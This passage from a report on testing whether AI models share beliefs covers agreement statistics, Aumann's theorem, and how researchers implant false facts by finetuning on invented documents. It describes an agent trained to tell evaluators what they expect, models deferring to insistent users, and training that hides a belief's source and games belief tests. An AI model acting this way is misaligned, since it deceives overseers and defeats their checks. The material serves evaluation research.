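| Does the oven hum while it heats? | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Do two trays of biscuits brown evenly at once? | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.82 |

The questions rely on beliefs about recipe cards, noise and the flow of hot air. If the evaluator got one conditional badly wrong, that row would probably give a different estimate from the others. Unrelated errors in all three rows could produce matching estimates only by coincidence, which becomes less likely with each question that depends on new assumptions.

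Errors that affect every question in the same way are harder to detect. If the evaluator swaps the two conditionals in every row, changing P(H) to 1 − P(H) keeps each predicted P(Q) the same. The three estimates become 0.20, 0.23 and 0.18, which agree with one another as closely as before. This would happen if a system used "fan oven" to mean a conventional oven and the evaluator didn't know. Quine made a more general claim, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, that a speaker's observable behaviour can't determine one uniquely correct translation. In the oven example, however, the evaluator can tell which meaning the system intends by showing it pictures of both kinds of oven and asking which has a fan.

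A system that tells evaluators what they expect to hear is a more serious problem. Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is always correct. Training may instead produce the kind of agent Christiano worried about, which predicts the evaluators' conclusions. The theorem concerns training rather than testing, but such an agent would undermine the reply to the regress. Its conditionals and answers would be consistent because they would all follow the evaluator's beliefs about ovens. The table would then show what the system thinks the evaluator believes. Varying the background assumptions in the questions helps only if the system can't predict which answers the evaluator would accept.

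Every background belief therefore needs support from another. In practice, the evaluator stops checking at conditionals that nobody has a reason to misreport, such as how often fans hum, and states that the result depends on them.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

So far, the two systems have not communicated. If they could tell each other their credences, one might expect any remaining disagreement to be informative. In 1976, the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem about when such disagreement is possible. It has three conditions:

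1. *A common prior.* Before receiving any private information, both agents assign the same probabilities to everything.
2. *Bayesian updating.* Each agent revises its probabilities correctly, by Bayes' theorem, when it receives information.
3. *Common knowledge of the results.* Each agent knows the other's updated credence in H, knows that the other knows its own, and so on without end.

If all three conditions hold, the two credences in H are equal. The agents can't "agree to disagree", even if neither reveals its evidence.

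The proof is short. A's possible pieces of information divide the situations consistent with what is common knowledge into groups. Because A's credence in H is common knowledge, it must be the same, q<sub>A</sub>, in every group. The probability of H given what is common knowledge is an average of A's credences across the groups, so it is also q<sub>A</sub>. The same reasoning applied to B shows that this probability is q<sub>B</sub>. Since the agents have the same prior, they calculate the same probability, so q<sub>A</sub> = q<sub>B</sub>.

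Suppose two agents both start with a credence of 0.5 that an oven has a fan. The first reads a review that is four times as likely if the oven has a fan as if it doesn't, and moves to 0.8. The second reads a repair bill that is half as likely if the oven has a fan, and moves to one-third. When they announce these figures, each can work out how strong the other's evidence is, if both know what kinds of evidence the other might have seen. If the two documents are independent given whether the oven has a fan, the combined odds are 4 × ½ = 2 to 1, so both agents move to two-thirds, which is higher than the average of their announcements, 0.57.

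### Whether language models meet the conditions

Konigsberg argues in *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?* that similarities between language models can misleadingly make them seem better suited to the theorem than people are. Many models learn from much the same text, and when developers set up a debate between two models, each reads everything the other writes.

The nearest equivalent to a prior is a model's weights, which depend on its design, random starting point and later training as well as its training data. Two copies of one model share their weights, but overlapping training data do not give different models a common prior. Models also don't update as the theorem requires, because their answers can change when someone rewords a question, which would not happen with an ideal Bayesian agent. The closest they come to common knowledge is reading another model's output in full, and even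 then a model that reads "80%" has to assume that it is a sincere report of a credence.

Konigsberg's main objection is that language models have no beliefs of the kind the theorem concerns. A model may write that the chance of rain is 70% because those words are a likely continuation of the text, without having assigned rain a probability of 0.7. When a model seems to change its mind in a debate, it is responding to a longer text, but no stored belief has changed. Konigsberg therefore distinguishes *genuine disagreement* from *pseudo-disagreement*. Genuine disagreement arises when agents with a common prior have seen different evidence, so an agent can infer from it that another knows something it doesn't. Pseudo-disagreement arises from random sampling or from differences in how developers built the models, and doesn't support that inference.

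The argument is strongest for two copies of one model that give different answers to the same prompt. Neither copy has information that the other lacks, so the difference comes from sampling. The argument is weaker for models with different training. Konigsberg holds that different training data make models different functions without giving either one private evidence about the world. But if only one model was trained on the bakery's oven manual, its answer may carry information about the oven, and a disagreement with the other model could be a reason to look for that information. Agents that search different documents before answering more clearly have private evidence.

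Konigsberg considers the reply that models have internal states that track truth. He compares such states to a thermometer, which tracks temperature without believing that it is cold, and adds that later training can make what a model says differ from what it represents. The comparison fits a state that affects only one kind of output, but it fits less well with Smolin and Wilder's finding that, in strong models, a single number predicts judgements, bets and decisions about the same case. Konigsberg reports no experiments, and his paper doesn't rule out belief in this report's working sense. It does show that Aumann's theorem gives evaluators no general reason to expect two models to converge.

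### Disagreement that survives an exchange

Even for ideal agents, persistent disagreement shows only that at least one of Aumann's conditions has failed, not which one. When two language models keep disagreeing, the cause might be different priors, evidence that neither mentioned, a misunderstood term, random sampling or an instruction to defend a position.

Sharing evidence can increase a disagreement. Suppose systems A and C both learn from the recipe card that Q is true. By Bayes' theorem, A's credence in H rises from 0.8 to 0.72 ÷ 0.76, or about 0.95. C's falls from 0.2 to 0.04 ÷ 0.76, or about 0.05. The gap grows from 0.6 to about 0.9 because A treats Q as evidence for H, while C treats it as evidence against H. If C had A's conditionals, its credence would rise to about 0.53 and the gap would shrink. An evaluator who sees two systems move apart after reading the same document should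 therefore check what each one infers from it.

Agreement after an exchange is also ambiguous, because one system may have learned something from the other or may have deferred to it, as many models do when a user insists. It is also little evidence that the two shared a belief beforehand. The evaluator should record each system's answers before the exchange and ask again afterwards without the other system present. If the models have no memory between conversations, the evaluator can include the evidence they exchanged in the new prompt but leave out their opinions. If the systems then agree, unshared evidence is a good explanation for their initial disagreement.

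### Controls and their side effects

Evaluators can control the linking beliefs in several ways, but each method can also change what the test measures.

The simplest control is to *state a date* in the question. A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the point at which its training data end. Suppose an oven maker changed the cake setting in its manual from 350°F to 340°F in March 2026. A model with an earlier cutoff will answer 350°F and a newer one may answer 340°F, although they agree about what the manual listed before the change. Asking both what the manual listed in January 2026 removes the mismatch. But the question is then about the past, so a match doesn't show that the models agree about the current setting. Mentioning today's date instead may lead the older model to suspect that the manual has changed and to become less confident. The evaluator should also take each cutoff from the developer's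 documentation, since a model may be wrong about its own.

*Shared context documents* give both systems the same background information. For the card question, the evaluator could supply a page explaining that fan ovens transfer heat faster and usually need lower settings. System C might then correct its mistake about fans, which would make its answer about the card a better guide to its belief about the oven. The page must not mention the bakery's own oven, or the evaluator will be measuring how well the systems read rather than what they believe. A pressure prompt must not contain new evidence for the same reason. Even if the page is general, a system may follow it for the rest of the conversation without relying on it anywhere else.

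*Defining terms* is useful when the two systems may understand a claim differently. For example, the evaluator can define a fan oven as one in which a fan circulates hot air during baking, which excludes ovens whose only fan cools the electronics. A careless definition can change the claim being tested. If the evaluator defines a cake's "usual setting" as the one printed in most cookbooks, a system that thinks most cookbooks are wrong will give the cookbooks' figure instead of its own.

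With *conditional questions*, the evaluator leaves the systems' beliefs as they are and asks what would follow from an assumption. For example, "If the oven has a fan, what setting does a sponge need?" allows a comparison between two systems that disagree about the oven. Such questions are also the most direct way to measure the conditionals in the formula. However, the word "if" may lead a model to treat the question as a puzzle or fiction. The question may also suggest an answer. System B saw no connection between ovens and recipe cards, but it may infer one when an evaluator asks about the two together. The evaluator can keep this from changing B's answer about Q by asking about Q in a separate conversation from the conditionals.

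An evaluator can estimate the conditionals without hypothetical questions by using *matched control claims*. The evaluator describes two other bakeries that are as similar as possible to the first, except that one is known to have a fan oven and the other a conventional one, and asks the card question about all three. Suppose system A gives probabilities of 0.76 for the original bakery, 0.9 for the one with a fan oven and 0.2 for the one with a conventional oven. System D gives 0.55, 0.60 and 0.35. Their answers about the original bakery differ by 21 percentage points because D treats recipe cards as a less reliable guide to ovens, but D's credence in H is (0.55 − 0.35) ÷ (0.60 − 0.35) = 0.8, the same as A's.

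This calculation assumes that each system reasons about the original bakery as it does about the other two. If the original is a famous bakery whose recipes appear in the training data, a system may remember the card, and the controls will then give the wrong conditionals. The evaluator could also bias the result by keeping only the controls on which A and D already agree. Their conditionals would then look more alike than they are, and some of the measured agreement would again come from the evaluator.

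## Two models: when agreement is more than expected

Test questions can bias a comparison, as can choosing controls on which the two systems already agree. The last premise in the inference from "same answer" to "same belief" is that the match is not an artefact of the test format. Absurd wrong options produce such matches, and so do less obvious features, such as a test's mix of easy and hard questions. Evaluators therefore compare the observed agreement with a *baseline*, the agreement they would expect from two systems that answer independently, and call the difference *excess agreement*.

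### A shared belief and a common source

Excess agreement can help show whether two models' answers across many claims depend on a common source, such as overlapping training text. It can't establish that the models share a particular belief, such as that cakes bake at 350°F, because that depends on each model's state with respect to that one claim.

Two models can share a belief without agreeing more often than expected, and vice versa. Suppose one model learns about baking from French cookbooks and another from American oven manuals, with no text in common. Both come to believe that cakes should be baked at 350°F because that is correct. They share the belief, but they agree no more often than any two independent learners with their accuracy would. Two models trained on the same cookbook get most of their answers from a common source, but they may disagree about cakes if a developer has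 since corrected one of them.

An evaluator with good evidence about each model's belief in a single claim therefore doesn't need to find excess agreement. The baseline is still useful because it shows how many matches the test would have produced anyway. When the two models' beliefs come from a common source, the second model's agreement adds less evidence that the claim is true.

### The simplest baseline and the effect of difficulty

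Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions and are right with probabilities p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>. They are independent if knowing whether one is right about a question says nothing about whether the other is. They agree when both are right, which has probability p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>, and when both are wrong, since a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. The expected agreement is:

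p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)

With accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, the expected agreement is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. If both models had an accuracy of 0.95, it would be about 0.91, so accurate models agree on most questions whatever their origins.

This formula treats all questions as equally hard. Suppose instead that half are easy and both models always get them right. On the hard half, the first model is right 80% of the time and the second 60%. Their overall accuracies are still 0.9 and 0.8. They agree on every easy question and on 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 of the hard ones, so their overall agreement is 0.78. The models are independent on every question, yet they appear to agree 0.04 more than expected.

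A larger test would not correct this error. With 1,000 questions, 0.78 is almost three standard errors above 0.74, so a significance test would probably find the excess significant, even though it comes entirely from the choice of baseline.

If p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> vary from question to question, agreement between independent models will exceed the baseline by twice the covariance of the two probabilities, which measures how far they rise and fall together. Here the average of p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> is (1 + 0.48) ÷ 2 = 0.74 and the product of the averages is 0.72, so the error is twice the difference, or 0.04.

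The covariance can also be negative. Suppose the first model answers all baking questions and 80% of history questions correctly, while the second answers 60% of baking questions and all history questions correctly. If the test has equal numbers of each, the models will agree on only 70% of questions. A baseline of 74%, calculated from their overall accuracies, could then hide a real dependence between the models.

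### CAPA

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity called CAPA, for "chance adjusted probabilistic agreement". It extends an older measure, *error consistency*, which counts two models as agreeing whenever both are right or both are wrong. On a multiple-choice question, error consistency would treat a model that answers 325°F and a model that answers 450°F as agreeing, because both answers are incorrect. CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement. It also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, rather than only its top choice. The formula is:

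CAPA = (c<sub>obs</sub> − c<sub>exp</sub>) ÷ (1 − c<sub>exp</sub>)

The observed agreement, c<sub>obs</sub>, is the chance that the models would choose the same option if each picked one at random according to its own probabilities. Suppose one model gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 to 325°F, 350°F and 375°F, and another gives 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The chance of a match is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.47. The evaluator averages this chance over all the questions.

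The expected agreement, c<sub>exp</sub>, resembles the simple baseline:

c<sub>exp</sub> = m<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub> + (1 − m<sub>1</sub>)(1 − m<sub>2</sub>) × (average of 1 ÷ (k − 1))

Here m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and k is the number of options. Dividing by k − 1 assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is zero when two models agree as often as this baseline predicts, positive when they agree more and negative when they agree less.

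CAPA measures whether two models are confident and doubtful about the same questions, not whether they have the same credences. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to the correct answer on every yes-or-no question, and an evaluator compares it with an exact copy of itself. Both c<sub>obs</sub> and c<sub>exp</sub> are 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so CAPA is zero although the credences are identical. On yes-or-no questions, the numerator of the formula is exactly twice the covariance between the probabilities the models give to the correct answers. Differences in difficulty can make this covariance positive even when the models are independent. The two models in the example with easy and hard questions would score 0.04 ÷ 0.26, or about 0.15, if their stated probabilities matched their accuracy.

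Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 open models on two collections of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Similarity increased with accuracy on both collections.

A small comparison suggests that later training contributes to the similarity. The base versions of Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which come from different developers, had a CAPA of 0.04, while the versions trained to follow instructions had a CAPA of 0.17. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may use similar data for this stage, but a comparison of so few models is only weak evidence of a common source.

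They also found that models acting as judges favour similar models. Nine judges marked written answers from other models without seeing the correct ones. Each judge's marks correlated with CAPA, at between 0.35 and 0.65, even after the researchers controlled for the answering model's accuracy. A judge similar to the model it is marking tends to accept mistakes it would make itself. This matters when an evaluator relies on a model to decide what other models believe.

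### When two models give the same wrong answer

When models agree on a good test, they mostly agree on correct answers, and the fact that those answers are true can be enough to explain the agreement. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer. They studied over 350 models across two public leaderboards and a task in which models rated job applicants.

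| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard (Hugging Face) | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than the random rate. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking them. Such close agreement is hard to explain without a common source.

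More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for whether the models shared a developer. According to their equation for HELM, two models of average accuracy from different developers should give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure rises to about 74%.

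The random rate assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true. If one wrong option accounts for about 75% of errors on every question and the other two share the rest equally, two independent models will choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both are wrong (0.755² + 2 × 0.1225²). The HELM average alone therefore doesn't show that the models depend on each other. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats wrong answers as interchangeable and ignores differences in difficulty.

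Mistakes in the answer key could also make accurate models look more alike. If the key lists 450°F as the temperature for baking a cake, every model that correctly answers 350°F will appear to make the same error. As models improve, they make fewer real errors, so mistakes in the key account for a larger share of the questions they appear to miss.

For this reason, questions that every model misses deserve particular suspicion. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 such questions when 37 models took a test of more than 12,000. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular wrong answer to a question. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%, with no clear concentration in between. An evaluator should check the answer key for the questions near 100% before concluding that the models share a misconception.

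Questions without listed options avoid some of these problems, because independent models would almost never invent the same wrong answer by chance. In *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026), Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues examined mathematics problems without listed options. When more than one model got a problem wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. This is stronger evidence that the models have something in common than a similar rate on multiple-choice questions would be. But the models could still be making a mistake that the problem invites, such as forgetting to halve a result, rather than sharing a false belief.

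### Letting the baseline account for difficulty

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both leaderboards with a baseline that includes difficulty. Garg was also a co-author of the study by Kim and colleagues. The new baseline comes from *item response theory*, which psychologists developed to analyse human test results. It gives the probability that model j answers item i correctly as:

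Φ(a<sub>i</sub>θ<sub>j</sub> + d<sub>i</sub>)

Here θ<sub>j</sub> is the model's ability, d<sub>i</sub> sets how easy the item is, and a<sub>i</sub> sets how much ability matters for it. The function Φ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The researchers estimate all these values from the models' answers. For each answer, they calculate a *residual*, which is the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the predicted probability. If two models' answers are independent once ability and difficulty are accounted for, their residuals should be uncorrelated. If both models tend to do worse than predicted on the same items, their residuals will be positively correlated.

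Once Jo and colleagues included question difficulty in their equation, the correlations between models became much smaller, and some changed from strongly positive to slightly negative. When they used the same equation but gave every question the same difficulty, the large correlations remained. Much of the apparent dependence therefore came from models succeeding on the same easy questions and failing on the same hard ones.

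This seems to contradict a check by Goel and colleagues, but they were testing a different question, whether difficulty explains why similarity rises with accuracy. They sorted questions by how many models answered them correctly and found that average similarity was about the same in every group and only slightly higher for the hardest questions. They concluded that difficulty was not an important cause of the trend. Because difficulty can still vary within each group, their check does not settle what Jo and colleagues tested, which is how much of the similarity remains once each item has its own difficulty.

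The smaller correlations also do not prove independence. In their main analysis, Jo and colleagues treated each answer option as a separate item, so a wrong option that many models choose becomes a "difficult" item. Suppose most models on a leaderboard have learned from the same faulty cookbook that cakes bake at 450°F. The baseline would treat 450°F as an option that is hard to reject, so the shared misconception would not count as excess agreement. Using whole questions as items gave similar results but has the same weakness, since a question that most models miss for this reason would count as hard.

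The difficulty values therefore reflect both the question and the models. An evaluator could reduce this problem by estimating difficulty from a separate group, such as human test-takers or models trained on different text. This would only partly solve it, because people hold some of the misconceptions that appear in the text they write.

### How a uniform set of models hides its uniformity

Jo and colleagues showed this problem using 57 small models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty of these were *random forests*, which combine the results of many decision trees. The random forests should behave much alike, but they appeared uncorrelated when the researchers analysed them alone. Their similarity emerged only as the researchers added other kinds of model and re-estimated the difficulties. Similarly, OpenAI's models on HELM appeared uncorrelated until the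 analysis included models from other companies.

Three identical models all get the same questions right and the same questions wrong, say 80% right and 20% wrong. An evaluator who sees only these models can fully explain the results by assuming that 80% of the questions are very easy and 20% are very hard, and so has no reason to suspect that the models are copies. If a fourth model of similar accuracy misses different questions, then some of the 80% aren't easy for every model, and the agreement among the first three needs another explanation.

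Adding models doesn't help if they are similar to the ones already being compared. An evaluator comparing two recent models should also include some that differ in developer, training data and design, even if nobody is otherwise interested in them.

### Why a rich enough baseline explains everything

Besides difficulty, a baseline could include features such as a question's subject, length and style, and each addition can explain more of the agreement. Jo and colleagues prove that adding features can eventually explain all of it. For any pattern of right and wrong answers from any number of models, there is a baseline that reproduces the pattern exactly and in which the models are independent once the hidden features of each question are fixed.

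The proof for two models needs only four kinds of question: those both get right, those only the first gets right, those only the second gets right, and those both get wrong. Within each kind, both results are certain, so neither provides any information about the other and the models count as independent. If the evaluator sets the proportions of the four kinds to match the data, no excess agreement remains, even if one model is a copy of the other. For m models, 2<sup>m</sup> kinds are enough.

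The leaderboard data showed the same tendency. When Jo and colleagues gave the models up to 64 separate abilities instead of one, the unexplained correlations shrank towards zero. An evaluator therefore can't choose a baseline by fit alone, because a complicated enough baseline will always fit. The restrictions that Smolin and Wilder placed on their equations for degrees of belief solve a similar problem.

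Jo and colleagues recommend three steps:

1. *Choose and justify the comparison.* The models and questions should be varied and representative. The evaluator should choose a set of reasonable baselines from a theory of how models answer, and decide what each baseline may explain away.
2. *Check whether the result is robust.* If every reasonable baseline gives the same result, the evaluator can defend it.
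3. *Explain any differences.* If the baselines give different results, further analysis may show which feature is responsible.

Jo and colleagues followed these steps by estimating two abilities for each model and looking at how the models were distributed. On HELM, the two abilities largely reduced to one, which tracked overall accuracy. This left open whether the models were independent or too similar for the analysis to reveal their dependence. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the models formed two clusters that matched neither overall accuracy nor strength in particular subjects, but corresponded more closely to the models' developers and families. Jo and colleagues concluded that some real dependence exists among the leaderboard models.

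In a test of common sources, the important decision in the first step is whether the baseline should include agreement due to shared training text. An evaluator who wants to know whether two models learned from the same sources should leave it out, because that agreement is what the test is meant to detect. If the aim is to find out whether one developer copied another's model, the baseline should include agreement due to widely used public text. Suppose the models with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 agree on 80% of questions. The evaluator should report an excess of 0.06 over the simple baseline and 0.02 over the one with easy and hard questions, and say which comparison fits the aim.

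### Agreement when there is nothing to believe

Two models can also agree because they react to a prompt in similar ways, even if neither has a belief about the subject. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested for this with questions that have no answer. They generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters, showed each one to several open models and told them to choose A, B, C or D. The models came from three families and ranged from 4 billion to 235 billion parameters.

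The researchers measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which uses the same formula as CAPA but calculates the expected agreement from how often each model chooses each letter. This accounts for the fact that many models have a favourite letter. If two models both choose C 70% of the time and each of the other three letters 10% of the time, they will match on 52% of strings by chance (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²). Kappa is above zero only if they match more often than that.

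Several pairs agreed more often than chance, with correlations of up to 0.35. The pattern was similar whether the randomness of sampling was zero or normal. Something in the strings must therefore have influenced different models in the same way, even though no choice was correct and the models had no relevant facts to recall.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute this to shared tendencies in the models' weights rather than shared knowledge. The experiment rules out knowledge of the answers, but it doesn't show where the tendencies come from. They might come from similar designs, similar training text or a simple habit, such as choosing a letter that appears in the string. The experiment also doesn't show how much the tendencies affect answers to ordinary questions. A model that firmly believes cakes bake at 350°F will probably choose that option whatever its letter, so the tendencies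 should matter most when both models are unsure.

An evaluator can add a similar control to a test of shared belief:

1. Write control questions in the same format as the real ones. Some should contain only random strings. Others should ask about invented things, such as the right oven setting for a "tamberry loaf".
2. Mix the controls with the real questions, and put each one to both models in a separate conversation with the same settings.
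3. Shuffle the answer options separately for each model and compare the content of the answers. A shared preference for the letter C will then no longer produce a match.
4. Measure how often this particular pair agrees on the controls, and use that rate instead of the chance rate for random guessing.

The two kinds of control detect different sources of agreement. Agreement on random strings can come only from reactions to the format or the characters. If both models answer 350°F for the tamberry loaf, they may be relying on a real belief that most cakes bake at that temperature, even though they can't know anything about this one. Such answers show how often the models can match by guessing from general beliefs.

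A simple calculation shows how the control changes a result. Suppose that two models share a settled view on a fraction s of the questions, and on the rest they agree only as often as they do on the controls, at rate g. The total agreement is s + (1 − s)g, so:

s = (observed agreement − g) ÷ (1 − g)

If the models agree on 82% of four-option questions and the evaluator assumes random guessing, g is 0.25 and s is 0.76. If the models agree on 40% of the controls, g rises to 0.40 and s falls to 0.70. The calculation assumes the models answer real questions they are unsure about the same way they answer the controls. It doesn't show which matching answers express a belief, so the evaluator still has to test each important claim with linked questions and choices.

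### What agreement says about truth

If two models agree, their answer is more likely to be true than if they disagree, but by how much depends on how often they make the same mistakes. For yes-or-no questions, an evaluator can calculate this without choosing a baseline. Let a be the rate at which the models agree, r the share of questions that both get right and w the share that both get wrong. Then r + w = a. The accuracies also fix the difference, because r − w = p<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub> − 1. Solving for r and dividing by a gives the chance that an answer they agree on is correct:

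P(right given agreement) = ½ + (p<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub> − 1) ÷ 2a

For models with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, the results are:

| Relation between the errors | Agreement | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, all questions equally hard | 74% | 97.3% |
| Independent, half the questions easy and half hard | 78% | 94.9% |
| The better model errs only where the other does | 90% | 88.9% |

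With fixed accuracies, the more often two models agree, the weaker their agreement is as evidence that an answer is right. In the last row, the second model's agreement slightly lowers the probability that the better model is right, because the better model is right 90% of the time overall and always right when the two disagree. Question difficulty matters here whether or not the models have a common source. On the hard half of the questions in the second row, an agreed answer is right only 85.7% of the time.

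Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether agreement among models could replace checking their answers. They asked five models yes-or-no questions from four collections, took 25 answers to each question from each model, and tried several ways of combining the 125 votes, including a simple majority and giving more weight to confident answers. No method consistently improved on single answers. On 100 questions about events after the models' training data ended, every method performed at about the level of guessing, since voting can't recover information that none of the models has.

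Some of these results are weaker than they look. Each collection had at most 100 questions, which is too few to rule out modest gains. On 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, each model's majority answer was right only 9% to 29% of the time, so agreement was evidence against an answer. But the test's creators had selected questions that leading models answered incorrectly. Such a collection will make agreement look misleading even if agreement is a useful guide on ordinary questions.

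More recently, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. That comparison alone doesn't prove that the models' errors are related, because a vote can do worse than the best model when the other voters are less accurate. But if 15 independent models each had a 75% chance of being right on every question, the majority would be correct on about 98% of questions. If the models' average accuracy was near 75%, they must often have missed the same questions, whether because they shared misconceptions or because some questions were hard for all of them.

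## A model and its developer

Two models may give the same answer because they learned from the same text, but a model may agree with its developer more directly because the developer trained it to give that answer. Suppose an oven maker trains an assistant on thousands of conversations in which the correct reply is "350°F". A version that relies on the figure might give this reply 99% of the time, and one that has only learned the reply might give it 97% of the time. The reply then multiplies the odds that the assistant believes the figure by 99/97, or about 1.02, so it is almost no evidence of belief.

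Claims that follow from the trained answer, but that the developer never trained on, are better evidence. They lose their value if the developer also trains the model to pass the tests. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) rewarded a model for acting on a false fact without mentioning where it had read it. The model then scored higher on several other tests of belief, but the researchers warn that training on a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust. An evaluator therefore needs to know which tests, as well as which answers, the developer trained on.

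Unlike most outsiders, developers can also train a model to accept a claim they know to be false. They can then check whether a test detects the resulting difference between the model's belief and their own.

### How to plant a false fact

Researchers call such a claim an *implanted fact*. In April 2025, Rowan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic described a way to implant facts by training a model on invented documents. They used it to set traps that draw out misbehaviour and to replace dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods. Later that year, Slocum and colleagues, a team that included Wang, compared this method with two others on 24 facts in four classes:

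| Class | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022 |
| After the cutoff | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days |

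For the last class, the researchers chose surprising real events and wrote versions in which those events did not happen. But some items on their list seem to give the real version, such as the June 2025 attacks on Minnesota lawmakers, which did happen.

The simplest of the three methods was *prompting*. Claude wrote 20 persuasive sets of hidden instructions for each fact, and the researchers kept the most effective one. The second method, *direct weight editing*, finds the layer where a model links a subject to an answer, such as cakes to 350°F, and changes the weights so that the subject leads to 450°F instead. The third was Wang's method, *synthetic document finetuning*, in which "finetuning" means further training of a finished model. It has four steps:

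1. Write a "universe context", several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true.
2. Have a language model plan, write and revise 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. Each is about 500 words or word fragments long.
3. Put the same short tag at the start of every document, and add 40,000 pages of ordinary web text. Without the tag and the web text, the model tends to mention the fact in unrelated conversations.
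4. Train the model to predict all of this text except the tag.

Writing the documents cost about $80 per fact. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, with one fact implanted at a time.

The universe context is necessary because a one-sentence claim leaves its consequences open. Slocum and colleagues ask whether the Earth's year would change if gravity followed an inverse cube law. For a planet in a circular orbit of radius r around a star of mass M, the length of the year, T, would be:

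Inverse square law: T = 2πr<sup>3/2</sup> ÷ √(GM)

Inverse cube law: T = 2πr<sup>2</sup> ÷ √(GM)

A different value for the constant G could keep the Earth's year at 365 days, but it couldn't also give Mars the right year. Mars is 1.52 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so under the inverse cube law its year would last 1.52², or about 2.3, Earth years. Its observed year is 1.88 Earth years. A model that accepts the inverse cube law could reject the observed year, the distance or the rule connecting them. The universe context can specify which to reject, so the evaluator knows what a believer should answer.

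### Whether the fact spreads

Slocum and colleagues used three tests of *generality*, how far an implanted fact affects answers on related subjects. In the first, models did practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. In the second, they answered questions about the fact's consequences that didn't mention the fact, such as what safety rules a commercial bakery needs. In the third, they made *Fermi estimates*, rough calculations built from a series of guesses. Both prompting and document training led models to use the implanted facts widely, although they used egregious facts less in the practical tasks. The model trained on inverse-cube gravity even changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Weight editing mostly failed to make models use the implanted facts this widely.

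Another language model judged each answer by reading its reasoning, and one set of published answers shows why the final figure alone would not have been enough. The implanted fact was that traders unconsciously favour prices in Fibonacci ratios. The researchers asked the models to estimate the yearly tuition revenue of courses combining psychology and finance in the northeastern United States. The document-trained model estimated $66 million and cited invented brain scans to explain the demand. The prompted model also mentioned the invented effect, but its estimate of $23 million was almost the same as the $23.4 million from the edited model, which did not rely on the effect.

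Results are hard to compare between tests because the scoring rules differ. If an answer about consequences mentions neither the true version nor the false one, the judge is instructed to count it as acceptance of the truth. In the Fermi test, the judge marks such an answer as ambiguous, and the researchers exclude it. If 30 answers out of 100 rely on the false version, 10 on the true version and 60 on neither, the first rule gives a belief rate of 30% and the second gives 75%.

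Slocum and colleagues also varied how many different prompts they used to generate the documents, keeping the total at 40,000. At one extreme, the documents only paraphrased the universe context. Variety made little difference to how models answered direct questions but greatly improved their results on indirect ones. A developer that trains a model on many rewordings of one statement can therefore get the answer it wants to direct questions without the belief having much effect on the model's other answers.

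Implanting a fact can also change a model's beliefs about unrelated claims. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a model with 3 billion parameters changed its beliefs about related claims as expected, but also about control claims, which should have stayed the same. A model with 8 billion parameters had more stable beliefs about the control claims, but its beliefs about related claims did not always change much. An evaluator who tested only related claims would conclude that the smaller model had adopted the implanted fact better.

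### Whether the fact survives a challenge

Document training differed most from prompting when the researchers challenged the models. In one test, they warned a model that it had just been trained on something false and told it to answer from common sense. In another, they asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the implanted fact. In a third, Claude argued against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the fact, while document-trained models usually kept it unless it was egregiously false.

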